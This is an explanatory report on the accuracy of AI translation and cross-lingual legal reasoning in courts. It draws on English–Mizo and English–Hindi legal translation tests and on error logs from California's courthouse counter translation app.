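# Reliability of AI translation and reasoning across languages in court settings

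## What do courts use AI for across languages, and what would make it reliable?

Courts in multilingual countries, and courts that serve many immigrants, use AI to translate text and speech. Most of this work is machine translation, in which software translates without a human translator. The software may be a dedicated translation system, such as the classic Google Translate engine, or a general language model, such as ChatGPT. Some judges and lawyers also ask language models legal questions in many languages, which raises the separate issue of whether a model reaches the same legal conclusion when only the language of the question changes. A model can translate a statute faithfully but apply it differently in Hindi and in English, or reason consistently from a bad translation.

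### Why courts want the tools

Court interpreters are scarce. Nearly 6.4 million Californians speak English less than "very well", according to the Judicial Council of California's *2025 Language Need and Interpreter Use Study* (2025). In March 2025 the state's courts could call on 1,856 certified and registered interpreters, 32% of whom were over 65. Spanish makes up about 88% of the work, but indigenous languages such as Mam, from Guatemala, and Triqui, from Mexico, are now among the courts' 30 most interpreted languages. *Court Interpreter Shortages Leave Defendants Waiting for Justice* (Austin, 2026) reports that Cook County, which includes Chicago, has fewer than 30 full-time court interpreters.

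Courts also consider AI to save money. California's yearly budget for court interpreters grew from $95.9 million in 2015–16 to $134.8 million in 2024–25. The Irish Courts Service spends about €4 million a year on translation and interpreting. Murphy (2026) reported in *Courts Service considers implementing AI translators in bid to save money* that the service was looking at AI to reduce that cost.

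In some countries, courts work in a language that some of the people they serve don't understand. India's constitution requires the Supreme Court and the High Courts to work in English. *Towards English–Mizo Legal Machine Translation* (Singh, Boyshana and colleagues, 2026) reports that speakers of Mizo, a language of about 830,000 people in the country's northeast, depend on informal, unverified oral summaries of the decisions that affect them. South Africa has 12 official languages, but English has been the only language of court record since 2017. When a witness testifies in isiZulu, the record is still in English, according to *From exclusion to inclusion*, a sponsored article in Daily Maverick.

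### Four uses, from low stakes to high

Publishing translated judgments for information, as India's courts do, carries the least risk. The English text remains official, so a mistranslation misleads readers without changing what the court ordered. It can still do harm if a litigant relies on it when deciding whether to appeal.

Mistakes in translated forms and guides matter because people act on them. *Machine Translation* (Spulak, 2025), a guide from the National Center for State Courts, which advises American state courts, gives the example of a wrong hearing date. Someone who reads it may miss the hearing, and then face arrest or lose the case by default. The guide accepts software for a first draft of a form, provided that a professional legal translator corrects the draft (known as post-editing) before anyone uses it. In August 2026, 35 legal and community groups called for a halt to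 AI-generated court translations without qualified human review, according to *Automated Translation Errors in California Courts Raise Concerns* (Chang, 2026).

There is no time to post-edit translations during live conversations between staff and the public. California's courts have used a translation app for these conversations at the counter. Spulak would allow software to direct a visitor to the bathroom, but urges caution when the visitor asks where to file papers, since a wrong answer can have legal consequences. Simple conversations also turn into complicated ones, and staff need training to notice when that happens. In one pilot that the center's staff observed, the software routinely translated "court" as a sports court. This confused visitors, and the clerks could not work out why because they did not speak the other language. Spulak rules out machine translation for speech in the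 courtroom.

AI errors matter most in material a judge relies on to decide a case, such as a translated text message, a foreign contract, a language model's answer to a question of law, or the results of a search through thousands of documents. The Daily Maverick article promotes tools that summarise and classify evidence "regardless of language", but a mistake in such a search can keep a document from ever reaching a lawyer. A judgment may rest on an error in translation or reasoning and show no sign of it.

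### How the software produces a translation

A neural machine translation system is a neural network trained only to translate. It usually has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes the source sentence, cut into words and pieces of words (tokens), and converts each token into a long list of numbers that depends on the words around it, so "sentence" gets different numbers beside "prison" than beside "grammar". The decoder writes the translation one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the encoded source and the tokens it has already written. The program picks a likely token and repeats the step until it picks an end marker. The probabilities come from training, in which developers give the network millions of sentences paired with translations and adjust its internal numbers to make those translations more probable.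 NLLB-200, which Meta built for 200 languages, is one such system.

A language model typically has no separate encoder. Developers train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text, most of which is not translation, and then train it further to follow instructions. A user enters a request, such as "translate this order into Korean", along with the source text. The model continues that text one token at a time, and the most likely continuation is a translation.

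A language model can translate even though it may have had no deliberate training on translation pairs. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) gives the prevailing hypothesis, "incidental bilingualism", which is that ordinary web text contains many sentences next to their translations and the model learns to translate from them. Further training still makes a large difference. In the same paper, Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, hallucinated (produced text with no basis in the source) in 19% of its translations at first, and in under 1% after tuning on 20,000 selected examples.

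Machine translation has almost fully moved to language models, according to *North Small Translate* (2026), a paper on one such model. A language model can process a whole document, which helps keep terms consistent across pages, and it can follow instructions about style. But size alone does not determine quality. Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) found that their specialised models of 1 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) matched or beat a general model with 70 billion in *Omnilingual MT*, a Meta project covering more than 1,600 languages.

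The American Translators Association, which Spulak quotes, describes machine translation as guessing based on "probability—not meaning" and warns that a user who cannot read both languages cannot tell whether the output is right. The description is crude for current language models, but the warning applies to them too. Fluent wording does not show that a translation is correct, because machine translation software and language models are both built to produce probable wording.

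### Low-resource languages

Both kinds of software depend on examples, and a low-resource language has little digital text, especially translated text, to train on. Alastruey and colleagues classify languages by their number of translated "documents", most of which are single sentences. High-resource languages have more than 50 million, low-resource languages have fewer than 1 million, and extremely low-resource languages have fewer than 40,000, roughly the Bible plus one other source. Translation quality was clearly better above one million documents. However, some languages with almost no data did well, probably because they closely resemble a well-resourced related language, and a few with plenty did badly, perhaps because the data were poor or covered a narrow range of subjects.

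Reliability also depends on the direction of translation. Models often understand a low-resource language tolerably but fail to write it. The Meta system reaches what its developers call "non-trivial performance", a modest standard, when translating from 1,600 languages but into only about 1,200. Software will therefore probably do better at translating a witness's statement into English than at translating a court order, which the witness has to obey, into the witness's language.

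The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to its digital resources. *Analyzing the Endeavours of the Supreme Court of India* (2023) applies a 2020 scale that sorts languages into six classes by digital resources, and no Indian language, not even Hindi, reaches the top class. A language can also have many resources overall but few for law. Missionaries devised the Mizo alphabet in the late nineteenth century, and religious writing still dominates the Mizo text available online, which leaves few examples of legal documents such as bail orders.

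### Why legal language is hard

Law is full of terms of art, words with a fixed technical meaning that may differ from the everyday one. Many have near-synonyms that a general translator might safely interchange but a legal translator may not. An accused person, unlike a convict, has not been found guilty. A petitioner asks a court for something, while an appellant challenges a decision a court has already made. Even after training on court judgments, the model that Singh and colleagues tested sometimes translated "accused" as a Mizo word meaning "troublemaker", which suggests guilt.

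Other terms name things that exist in only one legal system. Mizo has no native vocabulary for the common law, the English tradition that India inherited, so for each term a translator has to choose between borrowing the English word and finding a Mizo one. The professionals in the Mizo study kept "court" and "bail" in English more than 90% of the time, and replaced "accused" and "conviction" with Mizo words more than 90% of the time. No dictionary entry contains that rule, and software that lacks it can make serious errors. For example, in *MILPaC* (2023), an older test of Indian languages, a source text concerned "confidentiality rings", arrangements that limit who may see sensitive documents in a case. IndicTrans, a translation system for Indian languages, produced Bengali letters that spell something like "consensibility denticality ring".

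Sentence structure also makes judgments hard to translate. English sentences in the Mizo study's collection of judgments average about 22 words, but the longest has 223, and a single "unless" or "not" in such a sentence can apply to everything after it.

### Accuracy and critical errors

For translation, accuracy is how much of the source's meaning the output preserves, often counted as a share of sentences. For legal questions, it is the share a model answers correctly. An overall figure doesn't show which errors are critical, meaning translation errors that could change a right, duty, deadline, party or outcome. These matter most to a court, and even one can do damage. Spulak cites a 2021 study of hospital discharge instructions that found Google Translate 94% accurate in Spanish and 55% in Armenian. The study is old and medical, but a court translation with 94% accuracy could likewise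 still get the hearing date wrong.

Finding critical errors takes people who know the law and both languages, so researchers often use automatic scores instead. These measure how much the output overlaps with a reference translation, which is a trusted human translation of the same text. BLEU counts how many of the output's single words and sequences of two, three and four words also appear in the reference, and lowers the score if the output is too short. chrF++ mainly compares sequences of one to six characters, but also single words and word pairs. It suits languages such as Mizo, in which one root takes many forms. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

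Suppose the reference translation of a court order is "The court orders that the father must not contact the children or visit their school before the hearing on 14 March". The table shows the scores, calculated with the standard formulas, for two outputs that each differ from the reference in one word.

| Change to the sentence | Effect on the order | BLEU | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" is missing | Reversed | 87 | 95 |
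| "until" replaces "before" | None | 87 | 91 |

The two outputs score alike on BLEU, and the one that reverses the meaning of the order scores higher on chrF++. If a judgment had a hundred sentences of this length and its translation matched the reference except for the missing "not", the BLEU score would fall from 100 to about 99.9.

Singh and colleagues note that BLEU and chrF++ also reward copying, so a system translating legal text gains points for the easy task of leaving a statute's name unchanged. Both scores are useful for comparing two systems on the same test, but they don't estimate how many critical errors a court should expect.

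### Equal accuracy does not mean equal answers

When a model answers legal questions, a court needs to know both its accuracy in each language and its cross-lingual consistency, which is the share of matched questions to which it gives the same answer in two or more languages. The two measures can differ considerably.

A model that answers yes/no questions with 90% accuracy in both English and Hindi could give anywhere from 0% to 20% of litigants a different answer because of the language they used. On 100 questions, it makes ten mistakes in each language. If it gets the same ten questions wrong in both, all 100 answers agree, because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. If it gets a different ten wrong in each, 20 answers differ. In general, if it gets *k* questions wrong in both languages, 20 − 2*k* answers differ. If mistakes in the two languages were independent, they would overlap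 on about one question, and about 18 answers would differ.

A model can be highly consistent across two languages and still be wrong, because it can make the same mistakes in both. It may also give contradictory answers when a user repeats a question in the same language. A difference between one English answer and one Hindi answer is therefore weak evidence that the language caused it, and a fair test has to ask each question several times in each language.

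## How accurately does AI translate legal text into low-resource languages?

The accuracy of AI legal translation depends heavily on the language and on how much legal text the system was trained on. In a 2025 test of translation into Hindi, India's most widely spoken language, two language experts gave the best system about 85 points out of 100. For Mizo, a system trained on court judgments still translated legal terms differently from a professional translator in about a third of the sentences meant to test those terms. In about one in 50 of those test sentences, it chose a word that changed the legal meaning. Neither test measured how many whole judgments the systems could translate without critical errors.

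### The English–Mizo test

Singh and colleagues published the most detailed of these tests in 2026. No collection of legal text in both English and Mizo existed, so the team created one with 13,168 sentence pairs. Professional translators, all native Mizo speakers with degrees in law, English or Mizo, translated complete judgments of the Gauhati High Court and the Supreme Court of India. A second translator reviewed each document. Annotators then matched the sentences across the two languages, and two more native speakers independently checked every pair. The two checkers agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

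The team used 11,522 pairs for training and kept 1,000 for testing. It deliberately chose 800 test sentences that contain something that makes legal translation hard, such as a legal term, an abbreviation, a name or the title of a statute. The other 200 are general legal prose. The team tested the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Meta's NLLB-200, first as released and then after fine-tuning, or further training, on the 11,522 pairs. It did not test a general language model.

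Fine-tuning raised the BLEU score from 20.31 to 27.47 and chrF++ from 42.56 to 50.39. Both scores measure overlap with the human translation. The translation edit rate fell from about 78 to 66. This rate is the number of changes needed to make the output match the human translation, per 100 words of that translation.

These gains may be slightly inflated. The team removed any training sentence that shared more than 90% of its words with a test sentence, but the paper does not mention removing the rest of the judgment that the test sentence came from. The system may therefore have trained on other sentences from the same cases, an advantage it would not have with a new judgment.

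The scores also vary a great deal by type of sentence.

| What the sentences test | Number of sentences | BLEU after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Abbreviations | 220 | 34.05 |
| Names of statutes | 150 | 32.18 |
| Names of people, places and bodies | 200 | 26.33 |
| General legal prose | 200 | 21.14 |
| Legal terms | 230 | 19.71 |

The system translates best where it can copy from the English and worst where it has to produce a Mizo word. Litigants mainly need help with sentences that require Mizo words, so the overall score of 27.47 overstates the system's usefulness.

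### What the Mizo figures mean for a litigant

A BLEU score of 27.47 measures how closely a translation matches one translator's wording, not how much of a judgment a reader would understand. A second competent translator would also score well below 100. Mizo spelling lowers the score further. Writers may mark tone with a circumflex or leave it out, and 159 words in the collection appear both ways, including "chu", which occurs more than 5,700 times. If the software writes "chu" where the translator wrote "chû", BLEU counts the word as wrong.

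The edit rate has the same weakness. It counts the changes needed to match one particular translation, which came to 66 per 100 words. Making the output correct would probably take fewer. The rise of seven BLEU points is good evidence that training on judgments helped, but it doesn't show that a Mizo speaker could now follow a bail order. Showing that would require a test in which Mizo speakers read the output and explain what the court decided.

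The team's count of errors is more informative. In the 230 sentences that test legal terms, the system made the same choice as the translator in 150 (65.2%). In 50 sentences (21.7%) it kept an English word that the translator had put into Mizo, and in 19 (8.3%) it used a Mizo word where the translator had kept the English. (The paper's introduction describes the percentages as shares of narrower groups, but its table of errors counts both over all 230 sentences.)

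The harm from an English word left untranslated depends on the word. Typical examples are "evidence" and "learned", a courtesy title used in phrases such as "learned counsel". A reader who doesn't know "evidence" loses part of the meaning but can see that something is missing and ask about it. Some of the 50 cases may not be errors. Across the collection, the professional translators kept "evidence" in English about 37% of the time and "order" about 39% of the time, so another translator might have made the same choices as the software.

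A rarer mistake is the opposite one, translating a term that professionals usually keep in English. Professionals kept "affidavit", a sworn written statement, in English 94% of the time, but the system sometimes replaced it with a Mizo word. A litigant who has to file an affidavit may not recognise the Mizo word on the court's form.

The most dangerous errors were also the least frequent. In five sentences (2.2%), the system used a Mizo word that changed the legal meaning, such as "troublemaker" for "accused". In two (0.9%), it left out part of the sentence. A reader cannot notice either kind of error without the English text.

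Five cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the true rate of meaning-changing terms could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 5%. At a rate of 2.2%, if the errors occur independently, a judgment with 50 sentences of this kind has about a two-in-three chance of containing at least one such error.

The real rate of critical errors is probably higher than 2.2%. The researchers extracted terms, names and abbreviations automatically and then inspected the flagged sentences by hand. This method could miss a translation that has every term right but an "unless" in the wrong place. The error counts also don't cover the 200 sentences of general prose.

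The system reproduced names much more accurately. Of the 842 names the translator had copied unchanged from the English, the system preserved 814 (96.7%), altered 15 and left out 13. It also preserved 203 of 208 abbreviations. A litigant could usually tell from the output which case and which parties it concerned. But some of the changes to names matter. For example, the system turned "District Councils" into "District Council", which can change which body an order binds.

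### English–Hindi, with more data

Hindi has far more legal training text than Mizo, and researchers have tested many more systems on Hindi. Two teams did most of this work on Indian languages. Telem Joyson Singh of the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Guwahati led the Mizo study, and Kshetrimayum Boynao Singh of IIT Patna led the two Hindi tests below.

The 2025 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), a yearly event where researchers try many systems on the same material, included a test of English-to-Hindi legal translation. Singh, Kumar and Ekbal (2025), in *Evaluation of LLM for English to Hindi Legal Domain Machine Translation Systems*, scored 37 systems on 5,000 legal sentences, 100 of each length from 5 to 54 words. The sentences come from court judgments, contracts, legal notices and statutory documents, according to the dataset's description page, *WMT25 TS*.

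Two experts in English and Hindi then rated the 20 systems with the highest BLEU scores. They gave each system a rating from 1 to 100, considering both how much of the meaning survived and how natural the Hindi was. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro came first with 84.67, followed by Anthropic's Claude-4 with 82.00 and ONLINE-B, a commercial translation service that WMT lists under a code name, with 81.67. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was sixth with 80.67. NLLB, a dedicated translation system, tied for eleventh with 78.67. The developers of the leading language models have since released stronger ones, so these 2025 ratings probably understate what is possible now.

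Most of the ranking below first place means little. Three of the entries, HYT, TMTHY and Shy, have identical results on all six automatic measures in the paper, so they almost certainly produced the same translations. The experts nevertheless gave them 78.67, 78.33 and 77.67. If scores for identical text can differ by a full point, the two-point gap between second and eighth place is weak evidence of any difference in quality. Nineteen of the 20 scores are also multiples of a third of a point, which suggests that each is an average of fairly few ratings.

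A rating of 85 reflects both meaning and naturalness, not the percentage of sentences that were right. A smooth sentence that names the wrong party can therefore still score fairly well. The raters were language experts, and a lawyer might have judged some legal terms more harshly.

Long sentences were the systems' main weakness. Singh, Kumar and Ekbal report that scores dropped significantly on sentences of 36 to 54 words, where they see a greater risk of invented content and lost context. In the Mizo study's judgments, about one English sentence in 20 has more than 56 words, which is longer than any sentence in the WMT test.

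The second test was a competition, described in *Findings of the JUST-NLP 2025 Shared Task* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). Every team received the same 50,000 pairs of legal sentences for training, more than four times as many as the Mizo system had. Seven of the 24 registered teams submitted translations, which were scored on the 5,000 WMT sentences. The winners fine-tuned the 1.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB-200, the same size as in the Mizo study, and scored 51.61 BLEU.

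Barman, Mandal and Naskar (2025), in *From Scratch to Fine-Tuned*, started with a much weaker system, OPUS-MT, a free translation model from Helsinki. Fine-tuning raised its score from 9.39 to 46.03. They also trained a very small network from scratch, using only the competition's sentences, and it scored 37.77.

The table compares some of these results with those of the WMT systems on the same 5,000 sentences. COMET is a score from a neural network trained to predict human ratings. It compares the translation with both the source and the reference, and depends less on exact wording than BLEU does.

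| System | Trained on the competition's legal sentences | BLEU | COMET | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200, fine-tuned (winning team) | Yes | 51.61 | 76.36 | None |
| OPUS-MT, fine-tuned | Yes | 46.03 | 73.72 | None |
| Small network trained from nothing | Yes | 37.77 | 64.29 | None |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | No | 33.35 | 72.27 | 84.67 |
| Claude-4 | No | 31.09 | 70.99 | 82.00 |
| NLLB | No | 27.87 | 68.16 | 78.67 |
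| GPT-4.1 | No | 26.04 | 70.23 | 80.67 |

A small specialised system scores 18 BLEU points higher than Gemini. This gap probably does not reflect an equally large difference in quality, because another, tiny network trained on only 50,000 sentences also scores higher than Gemini on BLEU.

It falls eight points behind on COMET. Much of the specialised systems' lead on BLEU probably comes from learning the phrasing that the reference translators prefer. Part of the lead seems to reflect better translation, since the two fine-tuned systems also lead on COMET, by one to four points. Experts could determine how much by comparing the fine-tuned systems with Gemini on the same sentences.

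The second-placed team's model scored 50.19. The team first trained it on the easy and medium sentences, then used reinforcement learning on the hard ones, with a reward calculated from BLEU and two similar measures. Training on the scoring formula can also raise a system's score even if the system gets no better at conveying the law.

### Why BLEU scores from different tests cannot be compared

The BLEU scores of 27.47 for Mizo and 51.61 for Hindi don't show that Mizo translation is about half as good, partly because languages divide meaning into words differently. In COILD, a large collection of Indian translations, the Telugu sentences have about 31% fewer words than the Hindi sentences they translate. BLEU matches whole words, so one wrong ending lowers the score more in a language that puts more meaning into each word.

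Translation scores also depend on the writing system. Mizo uses the Latin alphabet, and 55% of the words in the Mizo judgments also occur in the collection's English vocabulary, so a system can score points by copying words from the source text. Hindi uses a different script, so a system usually has to convert a name into different letters before it can match the reference translation.

The choice of test sentences can change a score just as much. The same Mizo system scores 34 on abbreviations and under 20 on legal terms, so a test with more abbreviations would have given it a higher score. Versions and settings also affect scores. On the same Hindi sentences, NLLB without fine-tuning scored 27.87 in the WMT test and 23.72 in the test by Barman and colleagues.

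Even within one language, a higher BLEU score may not mean a better legal translation. *MILPaC*, the 2023 test, contains 17,853 pairs of texts in English and nine Indian languages, taken from guides to intellectual property law, a competition regulator's answers to common questions, and Acts. The researchers compared law students' ratings of translations with BLEU and similar automatic scores. The two agreed well for Hindi, but only weakly for most of the other languages. Automatic scores are therefore least reliable in many of the languages where courts have the fewest people to check the output.

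The WMT results for Hindi show some of the same mismatch between BLEU and expert rankings among good systems. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B ranked 19th on BLEU but eighth with the experts, while ONLINE-G, another commercial service, ranked fourth on BLEU and joint 13th with the experts. Across the 20 systems, the correlation between the two rankings is only about 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

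*MILPaC* also shows how quickly the field has changed. In 2023, the best systems were Google's and Microsoft's commercial translators and IndicTrans, which all outperformed the language models of the time. Two years later, the experts ranked language models first and second for Hindi.

### Other languages

The Guwahati team has also built a collection for Assamese, another language of India's northeast. *AssamLegalTrans* (Singh, Baruah and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 55,000 manually translated sentence pairs from over 500 judgments, about four times the size of the Mizo collection. The team tested NLLB-200, the Indian model Sarvam-Translate and commercial systems, and found that fine-tuning on judgments significantly improved translation. The remaining difficulties included legal terms, the spelling of names in Assamese script, abbreviations that need to be written out, and sentence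 structure. Good Assamese often needs an active verb where the English judgment has a passive one, and a mistake in that conversion could assign an act to the wrong person.

Fine-tuning also improves translation between Indian languages. In *COILD*, Singh, Mishra and colleagues (2026) collected 1.16 million human translations in 20 language pairs, starting from text originally written in Indian languages. They fine-tuned NLLB-200 and a small version of IndicTrans2, the successor to IndicTrans. Translation improved most for legal, government and scientific text.

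Native speakers confirmed many of the gains. Their average rating for preserved meaning in translation from Hindi to Sindhi rose by 2.41 points on a five-point scale, so NLLB-200 scored at most 2.59 before fine-tuning. Improvements were smaller for better-resourced languages such as Gujarati and Marathi, and translations in a few directions became slightly worse. These ratings cover all eight subjects in the collection, and only 200 of its 2,000 test sentences concern the judiciary, so the ratings are weak evidence about legal translation.

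Human translators can still outperform AI in some respects even when a language has abundant data. *TransLaw* (2025) tested a group of cooperating language models on Hong Kong judgments, for which official translations exist. Experts scored the translations on accuracy of legal meaning (60%), coherence (30%) and style (10%), and found the official human translations stronger in coherence and style. It is sensible to give accuracy the most weight, but a translation that reverses the meaning of a court order can still get a high average score if the rest is excellent.

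None of these results shows how well a leading language model would translate a judgment into Mizo. Tests on medical text give some reason for optimism. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) found that leading models preserved the meaning of patient education materials in Tagalog and Haitian Creole about as well as in Spanish. In *Labadain-MedQA* (2026), two health professionals gave high ratings to a language model's translations into Tetun, an official language of Timor-Leste, but rated human translations significantly higher for both accuracy and fluency.

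So a language model can produce a good translation even in a low-resource language. But patient leaflets are standardised and written to be understood, whereas a judgment may depend on the difference between two near-synonyms, or on a concept for which the other language has no word.

### What the tests leave out

Almost all these scores come from tests on isolated sentences, but courts translate whole documents. "He shall pay it within the said period" is easy to translate on its own, but the reader needs to know who "he" is and how long the period lasts. Software may translate "petitioner" one way on page 2 and another on page 9. Each sentence could therefore pass a test even if the document as a whole is misleading. The organisers of the Hindi competition acknowledge this limit and call document-level testing essential. Sentence-level scores may also understate how well language models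 translate, because these models can use the rest of a document to work out what a pronoun or defined term refers to.

The text in the tests is also cleaner than much of what courts receive. Some of the material in *COILD* came from scanned pages, and the researchers corrected the scanning errors and removed incomplete or ambiguous sentences. That is sensible for training data, but a court can't discard a sentence from a handwritten complaint or a threatening text message because it is ambiguous.

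The Mizo and Hindi tests also cover only translation from English into the local language, which courts need for judgments and forms. Evidence and complaints often need translating the other way. Software usually translates out of a low-resource language better than into it, but these tests don't measure whether that holds for legal text. *COILD* tests both directions, but between Indian languages, not to or from English.

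Counts of critical errors are the scarcest evidence. The Mizo study gives figures for dropped clauses and for terms that changed the legal meaning, but the Hindi tests report only overall scores and ratings. *LLMs for Legal and Linguistic Accessibility* (2025), an undergraduate thesis at Princeton, checked for errors more directly. It used small language models to summarise English judgments in Hindi, then tested the summaries with questions about the judgments. The summaries scored well on overlap with reference texts, but the questions revealed that they often misstated the court's reasoning. Summarising is harder than translating in some ways, since the software also has to choose what to leave out, but the method would suit translation too. A tester could ask readers of a translation what the court ordered, who has to obey and by what date, and count the wrong answers.

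## What went wrong when California courts used a translation app at the counter?

Staff in about half of California's 58 county courts could talk to visitors who spoke little English through the CA Courts Translator, an app that transcribed speech and then translated the text. Conversation logs from 2021 to 2023 contain serious errors. The app turned a clerk's instructions into nonsense, translated legal terms in their everyday sense and left out a "not". Many of the errors began before translation, when the speech recognition software wrote down the wrong words. Experts reviewed only the Spanish conversations, and the published records don't give an error rate for any language.

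### Testing before the launch

In 2017 a state commission recommended trying voice translation at filing counters and in self-help centres, where people without lawyers get help with forms. The commission thought the technology too inaccurate for hearings and trials, but expected it to widen access outside the courtroom and perhaps replace phone interpreters, who then cost between $0.99 and $1.99 a minute. A pilot's success would depend on how often people used the app, what it cost and how satisfied staff and visitors were, but not on whether the translations were right.

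A working group of judges, court staff and technologists then tested software from four companies. Members recorded scripts of typical counter conversations and scored each company's transcriptions and translations from 0 to 5. The results appear in the Judicial Council of California's *Voice-to-Text Language Services Outside the Courtroom* (2020).

| Company | Average score for transcription | Average score for translation |
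|---|---|---|
| Google | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Amazon | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| IBM | 3.6 | 0.5 |

A transcription earned a 4 if every word was right but the meaning was slightly off, and a 3 if most words were right and a follow-up question could clear up the rest. Even the best average was just below 4. The group judged this good enough for a pilot and suggested that users' technical difficulties might explain some of the low scores.

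The test didn't measure how transcription errors affect translation, because the group wanted to judge the two steps separately and translated only perfect transcriptions. That is a sensible way to compare companies, but a visitor at the counter needs both steps to work. Suppose the software transcribes 80% of messages correctly and then correctly translates 80% of those. If a wrong transcription never leads to a right translation, 64% of messages arrive intact. A question and its answer would both arrive intact about 41% of the time.

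The test covered only English and Spanish, and used people reading from scripts. Each company's translation score came from just 34 to 43 translations. Even the human translations in the scripts had mistakes. One translated a woman's "ex-husband" as "mi esposo" ("my husband").

The group recommended that the pilot focus on translation from English to Spanish. It also wanted the courts to save the conversations and use "quantifiable methods" to look for patterns of error.

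### What the courts launched

The app that followed covered more than 130 languages and dialects. According to a National Center for State Courts presentation in the Judicial Council of California's *Notice and Agenda of Open Meeting* (2025), the app used Google's standard neural translation system for every language except Spanish. For Spanish, the courts used a more advanced Google model that they could customise. Court staff and visitors could each speak or type, and the app displayed the original words and then the translation.

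Staff were supposed to use the app only when they had no other reasonable way to communicate, and only for short, simple exchanges. The guidance advised against using it for complex legal conversations.

Sources disagree about when the app launched and how many courts it reached. The presentation gives a launch date of July 2021 and a total of 28 courts. California Rural Legal Assistance's *Language Access in California Courts* (2026), a letter from 35 legal and community groups, gives a launch date of about 2020 and a total of at least 32 county courts. An official slide attached to the letter lists 31 courts, including one appeals court.

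July 2021 is the more likely date because the working group did not finish its report until October 2020, and the earliest log attached to the letter is from August 12, 2021. The court totals may differ because courts joined and left at different times.

### When the app wrote down the wrong words

Speech recognition software looks for the words that best fit the sounds, and it usually produces text even when no words fit well. In an app like this one, the translation software receives only that text, so it translates a bad guess just as it would a good one.

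The best-known example is from January 24, 2022. A visitor who had missed a payment deadline owed $700, and a clerk was explaining how to ask a judge for a lower fine. The app transcribed part of the explanation as "Sting the judge to reduce a fever". The clerk had probably said something like "asking the judge to reduce the fee". The app then accurately translated the incorrect transcript into Spanish as "Picar al juez para bajar la fiebre".

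California Rural Legal Assistance describes the instructions this visitor received as incomprehensible. According to the log, the clerk tried again eighteen seconds later and partly fixed the problem, as the visitor then received clear Spanish for "ask the judge to reduce the fine".

But the second attempt contained a less obvious error. The clerk apparently meant that the judge could also cancel the late fee. The app put a full stop after "fine", which turned the rest into an order to the visitor, "Cancele su recargo por pago atrasado". In much of Latin America, "cancelar" also means to pay off a debt, so the visitor could have read this as "Pay your late fee".

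Twelve minutes earlier in the same log, a visitor had used the verb in that sense to explain why a fine had gone unpaid: "no la cancelé, o sea no la pagué a tiempo", or "I didn't settle it, I mean I didn't pay it on time". The app left the accents off both verbs, which changed them from the past tense to commands. The clerk received "do not cancel it. In other words, do not pay it on time."

A missing comma caused a similar problem in Arabic. In October 2021 a clerk asked a visitor to fill out a sheet with the name of the person "getting the restraining order", and that person's phone number and address. The transcription ran the items together, so the Arabic translation became a request for the name of whoever receives the restraining order's phone number and address.

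The app also had trouble with legal terms in English. In one session, the clerk was probably trying to say "community debts", which in California are debts that a married couple shares. The log shows "No, Community deaths", then "deps", "deck" and "deaths", before the fifth attempt produced "debt". The five attempts took 55 seconds.

A more serious misunderstanding occurred when a Spanish speaker with a case for driving under the influence said the abbreviation "DUI" in English. The app wrote "DIU hay". "Hay" sounds like the English letter "I", so the software probably split the letters into a familiar abbreviation and a familiar word. DIU is Spanish for IUD, a contraceptive device, and the clerk read "I have an IUD".

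According to California Rural Legal Assistance, the visitor wanted the final document from the DUI case, probably for an immigration application. The clerk asked whether this was about a new case or an old one. The visitor said a new one, apparently meaning the immigration matter, and the clerk replied that the court had no cases for them. The visitor may have left without a document the court could have provided.

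A staff member in San Joaquin County complained that the app also picked up the voices of nearby clerks. This may explain an exchange from August 2021, in which a visitor asked how much something cost. The next message from the court's microphone began "Bored" and ended "I'm not really too sure like hot". The visitor received a Spanish message that the clerk wasn't sure it was "sexy".

In another conversation from that day, the app turned a visitor's first words into "Honda navi" and the next into "No vivos handanovic". The clerk treated the software's failure as the visitor's fault, replying "I don't understand", then "Because you don't make sense", and finally "We're done", about two minutes after the clerk's greeting. The advocates think the app had probably misidentified the visitor's language, but the visitor's later "porque señora" is Spanish, so noise or an unfamiliar accent could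 also have caused the errors.

Speech recognition errors, unlike translation errors, are sometimes visible to the speaker. A clerk who reads "reduce a fever" on the screen knows to try again. A visitor can do the same if they can read their own language and know to check.

### When the translation was wrong

The app also mistranslated words it had transcribed correctly, often giving them their everyday meaning instead of their legal one.

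| English in the log | Spanish translation | What the Spanish means |
|---|---|---|
| "no contest" | "no hay competencia" | there is no competition |
| "your citation" | "tu cita" | your appointment |
| "The notice?" | "¿La noticia?" | the news? |
| "Bring the paper" | "Traiga el periódico" | bring the newspaper |

The "no contest" error, from November 2023, could have affected someone's decision in a case. A person who pleads no contest accepts a conviction without admitting guilt. The clerk was explaining that this plea would reduce the cost of a traffic ticket. The translation also left out the words "plea offer", so the visitor had no way to know the clerk was describing a choice.

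The app could translate the same term in different ways. On December 10, 2021, it correctly translated "citation" as "citación", but less than an hour later it used "cita".

Some sentences can't be translated correctly without context. In September 2021 a visitor learned that a judge had rejected a request for a restraining order because it was on the wrong forms, and that a new one would have to wait until the next day. The visitor replied, "Pero tendré miedo si me hace algo." Spanish often omits the subject, and "hace" can go with "he", "she" or a formal "you". The app used "you", so the clerk received "I'll be scared If you do something to me". A human interpreter would have known from the conversation that the visitor feared someone else.

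The clerk seems to have known this too and 11 seconds later advised the visitor to contact law enforcement. The courts could have expected the problem, because the English version of one of the 2020 test scripts includes both possibilities: "you (he) can ask for an order".

The lost negation occurred in October 2021, when a Punjabi speaker came for divorce papers and a clerk quoted a price of $2,000. (If the visitor only wanted copies, that figure may also be a transcription error.) The visitor said they did not have so much money, but the app's English version read "I have so much money". The clerk asked how they wanted to pay. The app then produced "I have no money", 34 seconds after the first message, and the clerk's next reply shows that the clerk understood. California Rural Legal Assistance gives the visitor's words only in English, so it is unclear whether the app dropped the "not"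 in transcription or in translation.

If the visitor had spoken only once, the clerk would have had no reason to doubt "I have so much money." The sentence is odd at a court counter, but it is grammatical, unlike most of the speech recognition errors.

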